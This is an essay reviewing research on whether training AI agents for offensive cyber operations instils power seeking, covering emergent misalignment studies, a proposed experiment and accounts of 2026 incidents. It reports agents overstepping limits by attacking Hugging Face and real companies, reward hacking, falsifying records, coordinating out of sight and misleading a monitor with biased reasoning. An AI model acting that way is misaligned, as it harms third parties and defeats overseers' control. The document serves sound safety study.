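Suppose that every order in training is to take control of a machine, and the agent scores a point for each one it takes. It could learn to follow its principal, to raise its score or simply to acquire control. All three tendencies lead to the same actions and earn the same rewards, so training would not favour any of them. But they would produce different behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

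| Situation | Follows the principal | Raises the score | Acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command wants a machine back, but the agent scores points for holding it | Returns it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The order and the score both favour destroying a machine | Destroys it | Destroys it | Would rather keep it |
| The agent can edit the record of its score | Leaves the record alone | Edits it | Edits it only if that brings more control |
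| An office task offers access that the agent does not need and earns no points for | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |

Raising the score by editing the record is a form of reward hacking. It would be a serious fault, but it would not necessarily lead the agent to acquire servers. An agent that seeks only a higher score may destroy a machine that an agent seeking resources would try to keep. A real agent could also have a mixture of all three tendencies.

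*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how a purely acquisitive agent might behave. Its agents learned to maximise empowerment, their own influence over what happens next. In the survival game Crafter, they gathered many kinds of material, made tools, built a house, and learned to avoid or kill enemies, since dying would end their influence. An agent that came to value control might therefore protect itself even if nobody had rewarded survival. But empowerment was the objective from the start, so the experiment does not show that training an agent to seize servers would instil such a goal.

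Turner argues that ordinary supervision cannot distinguish an agent that wants power for itself from one that wants it temporarily for the task. Both take the same power-seeking actions, so rewarding either the outcome or the steps may reinforce either motive. Turner would prefer rewards that depend on the network's internal activations. But developers can partly address the problem without inspecting activations, by adding situations like those in the table to the agent's training. That would at least penalise a simple habit of acquiring power, although an agent that recognised the exercise could still behave as developers wanted during it.

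### Does reinforcement make power an end in itself?

A natural objection to Turner's sixth premise is that obedience explains the rewards just as well. A language-model agent has usually been trained extensively to follow instructions before it is trained on operations. If it then earns a reward for seizing a server on request, the update may just strengthen its tendency to follow instructions. The objection doesn't apply to the simulated attackers in CyberBattleSim, which receive no orders to obey. For language models, whether it holds depends on how the earlier training affects the later training.

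Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in simple mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these to reach another, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen. A simple ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted, for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, which object the agent would more often reach first.

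Agents kept some of their attraction to features of their first goal, even when the second stage of training no longer rewarded those features. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the agents' attraction to it. The agents then learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a certain level. If the agent learns all features equally quickly, the new values are

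w′ = w + ((c − φ·w) / |φ|²) φ

where w lists the old values, φ marks the features that the goal has, φ·w is the goal's present value, |φ|² is the number of features it has and c is the level at which training stops.

The server agent's task can be described by two features: someone ordered it, and it brings control. Let c be 1. An agent that starts with no values ends up with 0.5 for each feature, so it is drawn to control even without an order. If earlier training gave obedience a value of 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is split equally between the two features, and the agent ends up with 0.9 for obedience and 0.1 for control. If it first learned to value control at 0.8, the figures are reversed.

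This supports the reply to Turner as long as obedience is trained first, as it usually is for language models. It also suggests that developers who discover a tendency to acquire power should not count on later obedience training to remove it. In all three cases, though, the agent still places some value on control for its own sake. The calculation also assumes that the agent learns about orders as quickly as about control. In the mazes, agents tended to learn shapes more readily than colours. If gaining control is a more noticeable feature of an operation than the orders are, the agent will associate more of the reward with it.

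There are good reasons not to rely on these figures. Brown and Young used one type of small network in one kind of maze, and a version of their model that ignored the sequence of the stages predicted preferences almost as well. Obeying a command also means acting only when commanded, which a sum of separate values cannot fully capture. In language models, though, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) finds that earlier training affects later learning. After the same training in reward hacking, models with two different kinds of character training cheated on 52% and 13% of tasks in one coding test.

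Turner's sixth premise therefore describes a real possibility, but "likely" is too strong for agents that already follow instructions well. The premise becomes more plausible if every training order tells the agent to take something, since the agent then never has to check whether it has permission. Developers can avoid this by including machines in training that the agent could easily take but has no authority to touch. Walter and colleagues deducted 100 points when their attacker touched a decoy, and developers could apply the same penalty to these machines.

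## Experiments on whether narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

If Turner is right, an agent rewarded for seizing servers will also take more than it needs when it tidies a company's files. Testing this requires training a model on one narrow kind of task and then watching it do others. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, mostly with tasks such as writing flawed code or cheating on tests. When the narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, they call the result emergent misalignment. The model usually becomes malicious or dishonest in general, and a desire for power is only one possible part of that.

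### Insecure code, with and without a good reason

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained an unrequested and undisclosed security flaw. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

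Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. They trained one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure code, but the users in that second set of training data asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the user wants the flaws, the answers no longer imply that the assistant has malicious intentions.

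An agent trained for authorised operations resembles the model whose users wanted insecure code. It learns to do something potentially harmful, but someone has asked for it and given a reason. Both models in the experiment learned to write insecure code, but only the one trained to give it to users without their knowledge behaved worse elsewhere. This counts against the worry that learning to attack servers will by itself corrupt an agent. A command should perhaps worry more about training in which the agent deceives the command.

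The comparison isn't exact, because the teacher in the control wants the flawed code, whereas the owner of a seized server never agreed to lose it. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about hackers, and may associate taking over servers with criminals regardless of their orders.

The control data also turned out to cause some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the requested insecure code and then asked it questions about topics such as gender roles and making money quickly. It gave almost no misaligned answers. They then reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with the user preparing materials for a class and wanting the answer "for legitimate purposes only". On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, and the rate was much higher for some questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same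 wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

For the server agent, the form of a military order is the equivalent of the classroom wording. If training left a problem tied to that form, ordinary conversations and office tasks might not reveal it. It would appear during operations, when the agent has power to misuse. A test for carry-over should therefore include some office tasks written like military orders.

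Mixing in harmless examples can hide the problem in a similar way. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when Dubiński and colleagues asked it to format its answers like code. They also trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good examples. The second round of training reduced the rate with the code format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. A command would probably mix training for operations with a lot of ordinary work, so good results on ordinary questions would not be very reassuring.

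### Why a request makes a difference

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the control in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. Because the instruction already told the model to use Spanish, training could produce Spanish answers with less change to the model's general habits. The instruction didn't mention capitals, so the model learned to use them as a general habit.

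The same method worked on insecure code: telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues think that a user's request for insecure code works in the same way as such an instruction. By this reasoning, an agent ordered to seize a server during training would learn to seize servers when ordered to, because the order would explain the seizure. Brown and Young's calculation also suggests this, since an agent that has already learned to obey has less to learn about the value of control.

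However, the instruction has to describe the behaviour. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws gave no protection. An order to take one server would therefore explain why the agent took that server, but not why it also took spare credentials along the way, so taking credentials could still become a habit.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice, with different random seeds. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

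The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task, so Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training just before it appeared and keep an average of 93% of the skill. This failed for 12 models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, typically early in training, and no safe stopping point preserved even 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to reckless medical advice being much closer than insecure code to the harms in their test. Seizing servers is closer still to seeking power, so if they are right, stopping early would help least with power seeking, the tendency that matters most for the server agent.

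Newer models may be less prone to the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each kind, they calculated how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour the training had used up:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

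Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means the model now always behaves badly. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 and 0.001 for the two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may be misleading, because the model's unusual architecture meant the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched.

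Averages can also hide a large change in a single behaviour. Gemma-4-31B barely changed on most of the eight measures, but its Δ for deception was 0.425. A model could similarly become acquisitive and still have a good overall score.

Few of these experiments could have detected power seeking. It is not among the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured. Schreiber and Goldstein's test includes questions about power and self-preservation, but their main results combine these with six other categories. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Their main score counted malicious intent to harm or control people, but deliberately excluded a mere wish for more power. They also found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire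 for control than those trained on bad advice. That is suggestive, but the models only talked about control, and they had learned to betray their users.

Looking for an explanation inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an activation pattern that normally accompanies speech by morally dubious characters and that became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Directly strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

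If this is right, the effect of training an agent on operations may depend on what kind of character its behaviour suggests. A disciplined soldier and a criminal hacker might both seize a server, but the soldier would hand it back. Training that rewards handing the server back as well as seizing it would fit the soldier better. Nobody has tested this with servers, though, and an agent that takes on a soldier's character might also pick up other tendencies.

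### Permission to cheat

The models trained on insecure code copied answers that someone else had written. A server agent would more likely learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, which is closer to the setup in Anthropic's study of reward hacking by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in that study learned to cheat on programming tasks with faulty scoring, and then began to cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

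The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it did not become misaligned in other ways.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, along with hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end. Those given no permission to cheat also became more misaligned on a range of other tests, while those told that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

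Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model permission to cheat before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, then ran the same reinforcement learning without permission in the instructions. The documents seemed to work at first, because the model spoke well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

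A further experiment suggests why. Jose and Stastny wrote documents linking cheating with a tendency to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model reasoned more in terms of consequences. Training on documents could apparently create a new association but not break an existing one, such as that between cheating and being a bad character.

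A command could approve of seizing servers either by training the agent on doctrine and law beforehand or by stating the authority for each seizure in the training order. Jose and Stastny's results favour the second approach. They also suggest that an agent's sincere-sounding agreement that an operation is lawful is weak evidence of what it will learn from carrying the operation out.

Permission has drawbacks too. Telling a model that cheating is fine does not stop it from cheating, so telling the server agent that it may take any machine could teach it to do so. The permission would have to cover exactly what the command wants. The wording can also become a cue for bad behaviour later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. The model had written the training answers itself, as it would in reinforcement learning. When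 they later used the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned.

Jose and Stastny report that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from giving permission to cheat in the models it tested. Learning to cheat also does not always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, its main misalignment score was still 0%, although it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

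One of Jose and Stastny's tests comes close to measuring power seeking on a model's own behalf. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can bring this about by fabricating evidence against a colleague. Models trained on the documents fabricated evidence more often than models that weren't. But the expansion would also increase the AI's trading returns, so a model that framed a colleague may have been going too far in trying to do its job. A version in which the expansion brought no extra returns would separate the two motives.

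### Good character under bad rewards

Commanders may hope that an agent with firm principles will resist any bad lessons in its training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports a hard test of this idea. Researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules. The rules included avoiding helping anyone cause serious harm and preferring six kinds of cheese. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rule about harm, but only when a harmful request was rewritten as a maths problem.

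After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82% in models without the character training, and had reached 60% in models with it. After 120 steps, the two kinds of model were about equally harmful. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the rise further, but the character-trained models still ended up giving harmful answers 65% of the time. Leaving the rule about harm out of the constitution made little difference to the delay, so the rule does not seem to have caused it.

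The character-trained models appeared to retain their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model's reasoning included such an argument in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification.

A server agent could learn to reason about scope in the same way. If its orders forbade touching neutral machines but its score rose whenever it captured one, it might learn to argue that each neutral machine was really part of the target. Reviewers who could see the agent's reasoning could at least look for this argument, but if they accepted it, they might record an overreach as an authorised step.

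The results on carry-over are more encouraging. After gpt-oss-20b learned to answer harmful requests written as maths problems, its answers to plainly worded harmful requests hardly changed. The training had included both kinds of request and penalised harmful answers to the plain ones, which supports including forbidden machines in the server agent's training. There was a little carry-over, as the model also became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests written as code.

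Teaching the model a reason for its rules did not make them last longer. One version of the constitution derived the rules from loyalty to the United States, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third gave no reason. The rules held up about equally badly under all three. Later training often weakened the model's preference for America, even when that training still rewarded following the constitution, whereas its preferences about cheese mostly survived. These results give a command little reason to expect that patriotism will keep its agents within their orders.

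The researchers also trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Character training did not prevent cheating on those tasks, but the character-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model on a set of written tasks unlike those in training. Good character may therefore limit how far bad behaviour spreads to other tasks, even when it cannot prevent the behaviour that training directly rewards. All of these results come from a single small model, and the rewards for harmful answers were deliberately artificial. No sensible command would deliberately reward its agent for breaking the rules on half of its tasks, but a scoring system that counts captured servers could do so by accident.

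### Training to beat a rival

Military training also differs from most of these experiments in having an opponent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to compete for customers, voters and social media users. In each round, 20 simulated people judged two versions of a message, and the model learned from the winner. El and Zou did not reward dishonesty, and they instructed the models to stick to the truth.

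The models still became less truthful. El and Zou measured five kinds of misconduct in two models and found increases in nine of the ten combinations. The starting rates were often low. False claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under one training method. In the other model, disinformation on social media fell.

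This resembles overreach, but El and Zou tested the models only on the kinds of task they had trained them for. Their work shows that training a model to compete can lead it to ignore limits while competing, but does not show whether it would ignore them in other tasks.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to that question. Agents optimised only to win drifted towards deception, and deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones when the agents moved to other competitive settings. But all of those settings had an opponent to deceive, so the agents might still be honest in tasks without one, such as sorting invoices.

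### The missing experiment

No study on the preprint server arXiv appears to have trained a model on authorised offensive operations or wargames and then measured whether it seeks power for itself. Militaries may have run such studies privately. Research on strategic deception, a related subject, has a similar gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that in most such studies the model is told or strongly encouraged to deceive. These studies therefore cannot show whether a model would learn to deceive for its own ends.

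Developers are already adapting models for military use. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) increased the share of requests a military model answered by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. These figures measure how useful the model is to soldiers, and a tendency to seek power could leave both unchanged. There is some reason to check for that tendency, because when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it.

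The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could split copies of one model into four groups and train them on a simulated network, keeping the differences between groups as small as possible.

| Training | What the agent practises | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered operations | Taking the machines named in an order and handing them over | Measuring the effect of authorised power seeking |
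| Operations without orders | Taking the same machines for the same rewards, with no one having asked | Finding out whether authority protects the agent, as it did with insecure code |
| Ordered operations with forbidden machines | The same as ordered operations, but losing points for touching or keeping anything outside the order | Finding out whether practice in restraint helps |
| Ordered repairs | Fixing faults on the same machines with the same tools | Separating the effect of power seeking from that of extra training and skill |

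All four groups would then do work with no adversary, such as tidying files or scheduling meetings. Some tasks would offer the agent access it does not need. In others, the agent would finish with an account it ought to return, or would have to choose whether it or its principal should hold something when either would serve equally well. The researchers would count how often the agent took or kept power without a task-related reason. They would give each task once in everyday language and once in the style of a military order, to catch the kind of hidden effect that Dubiński and colleagues found.

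Suppose the original model takes unnecessary access in 5% of these tasks, compared with 8% after training on repairs and 12% after training on ordered operations. Domingues and colleagues' formula then gives a Δ of about 0.03 for the repairs and about 0.07 for the operations. Training of any kind would account for 0.03 of the operations' Δ, and learning to seize machines for the other 0.04. A researcher who compared the operations-trained model only with the original would attribute the whole 0.07 to learning to seize machines.

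An experiment would need nearly 900 independent test tasks per group to have an 80% chance of telling 8% from 12% at the usual significance level. Researchers would also have to repeat the training, because two runs with the same design can produce quite different models. With three runs per group, every run in one group would score higher than every run in the other by chance one time in ten. With five runs per group, this would happen about one time in 126. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs per group, each with only 24 steps of reinforcement learning, so such an experiment need not be prohibitively expensive.

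If agents trained on ordered operations took no more than those trained on repairs, Turner's sixth premise would look much weaker for obedient agents. If they took more, but agents trained without orders took more still, authority would offer some protection, but not enough. The group with forbidden machines would then show whether better training could close the gap. An increase only in tasks written as orders would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have misread the style as permission. Telling the agent explicitly that it had no authority to take anything extra would help settle whether it had.

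A good result in a small model might not hold in a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in their larger models, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the models that militaries intend to use. Some agents might behave well because they recognise the test, but a simple habit of taking access they don't need should still show up.

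## The 2026 incidents in cyber evaluations

No one has published that experiment yet, but a series of accidents in 2026 showed what some agents do when an offensive exercise goes wrong. AI developers and a government institute told agents to break into practice targets, and some of the agents then attacked real companies. Most of the exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Whoever runs the exercise is the agent's principal, and the practice target defines the exercise's scope. The agents left long records of their actions and written reasoning, so investigators could examine what they were trying to get from systems outside that scope.

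### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that each test whether an agent can exploit one specified software weakness. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way would count as failure. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards against hacking.

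OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that agents on the board gained access to the internet. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

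About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents might be responsible.

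The agents were trying to cheat on their exercises. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find private data that would show them how the scorer worked so that they could get past it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, and that the agents could have got full marks by submitting their flags.

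Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could receive more than one tag.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
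| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The AI model tagged learning about the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main reason for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully.

The two most common reasons suggest overreach, because the agents took unauthorised power to pass their test. Overreach is not a perfect fit, since many of them had decided that their exercise was impossible and wanted only a passing score, like the agent described earlier that learns to raise its score. But their interest in Hugging Face was still tied to the test. One agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets. It seems to have lost interest in the attack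 when the search found no connection. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had reason to continue, since the attack was succeeding.

Shared credentials and opportunistic exploration are harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. That could be a precaution of the kind gwern compared to insurance, or a habit of acquiring things, and the tags don't distinguish between them.

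Most of the agents seem to have known that they were exceeding their scope, although the evidence comes from automated searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. The searches found frequent remarks by agents that they were out of scope, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the exercise. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

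Some agents acted on their scruples. One refused to join, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But knowing the limits of the task was evidently not enough to make most of them respect those limits. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in. The searches found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

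Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. This matters for judging their motives, because an agent seeking power for itself would have had more reason to worry about the people who could shut it down.

### Impossible exercises and rewarded probing

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises in its version had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to use the board. Both patterns are consistent with persistent agents spending their time on impossible tasks looking for other ways to pass.

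The research model had also learned during training that looking for other ways to complete a task could earn a reward. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for changing it. The agent took full control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model, and found that unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during the run. Agents also learned to communicate through channels they were not supposed to use, and the more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

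This closely matches the middle of Turner's argument, in which agents complete tasks by gaining power and training reinforces the behaviour. But some of the tasks were not offensive. The post was an ordinary office chore, and OpenAI traces the first use of the package store that later hosted the message board to an agent that could not reach the files for its spreadsheet task. A command that worries about military training spilling over into office work should therefore also worry about the reverse, because an agent may already have learned from badly designed office tasks to get past obstacles by taking more access.

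OpenAI's review shows that the behaviour grew while training rewarded it, but OpenAI had no comparison run without those rewards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the steps easy so that the result would depend on willingness more than skill. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This agrees with the controlled studies of carry-over, in which learning to cheat sometimes led to wider misconduct. In Anthropic's simulation, that misconduct included taking power.

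Instructions also made a large difference. During the incident, the agents had short, generic instructions and none of the review systems that OpenAI offers customers. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the exercise by more than 99%.

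Such a large drop is easier to explain if the agents were overreaching. Clearer limits should have little effect on an agent with goals of its own, unless it takes them as a sign that someone is watching. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The result is less reassuring for a military command than for an ordinary customer. The command cannot just tell its agents to leave other people's infrastructure alone, because their job is to attack it. And when tens of thousands of agents can share what they find, even a rare break-in may start a large attack.

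### Claude's attacks on outside companies

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. It describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise.

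An outside partner built all the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours without contact with others.

| Model | What it gained | How it described the systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Credentials from one of 15 outside systems that installed its malicious software, and access to a security firm's database | A simulation | It ran out of time |
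| Internal research model | Access to one outside company's system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped the attack |
| Opus 4.7 (the run Anthropic studied most closely) | A real company's user records, some of which it changed or deleted | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Administrator access to an outside organisation's machine, and one person's details | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

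Mythos 5's run shows how far a chain of instrumental goals can lead. To capture the flag, the model decided to publish malicious software that its fictional target would install. Publishing required an account, and the account required an email address. The model wanted a phone number to register the address, and briefly looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Like the chess robot that acquires money for books, Mythos 5 sought money as a means to its goal, but it did not keep seeking money after it found a free email provider. Everything it sought was for capturing the flag, so this is a clear case of overreach. The agent ROME, by contrast, mined cryptocurrency that had no use in its task.

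In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic now identifies two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm.

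The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the run, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a message stated explicitly that the system was live and on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

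An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead its supervisor. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads agents' records for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Mythos 5's explanation that everything was simulated had apparently persuaded the monitor too. An agent's justification for exceeding its orders could mislead a commander in the same way.

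Opus 4.7 responded more to its principal's limits. It had found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Anthropic replayed the run with different pieces of evidence added and measured how often the model took any action against the company.

| What Anthropic added | Replays with any action | Replays with more than reading |
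|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, but signs that the model lacked authority did change it. An agent that wants to stay within its orders should respond this way, which counts against the idea that Opus 4.7 wanted the access for itself. It still overreached, because it hardly ever asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked if it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always said that nobody had.

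The other two models showed some willingness to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. An agent that wanted power for itself would be unlikely to keep trying to quit. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but this may have been luck, as it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic changed its instructions to let it quit without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of discovering that its target had gone. Both cases suggest that an agent with no acceptable way to fail may overreach because it has nothing else left to try.

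Telling an agent its limits once may not be enough, either. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The server agent's orders would usually come at the start of its operation, thousands of steps before it had to decide whether to touch a neutral machine.

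### Newer models and the UK tests

Anthropic then tested how common the behaviour was. It gave its models simulated exercises that they could complete only by going outside their scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer.

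These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because another AI model ran the exercises and tried to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the tested model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. But it had been just as ready to call the real internet a simulation, so its belief that a situation is fake is not much of a safeguard.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now regards leaving out some training tasks it had developed as a mistake. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected that they made models lazy and because employees found the version without them more usable. In a later comparison, additional training of this kind reduced the average score for biased reasoning from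 4.1 for the released model to about 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. This supports the earlier suggestion that an agent needs practice in leaving things alone. Developers might neglect such practice because an agent that accepts failure easily can be less useful.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour without any failure of isolation, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

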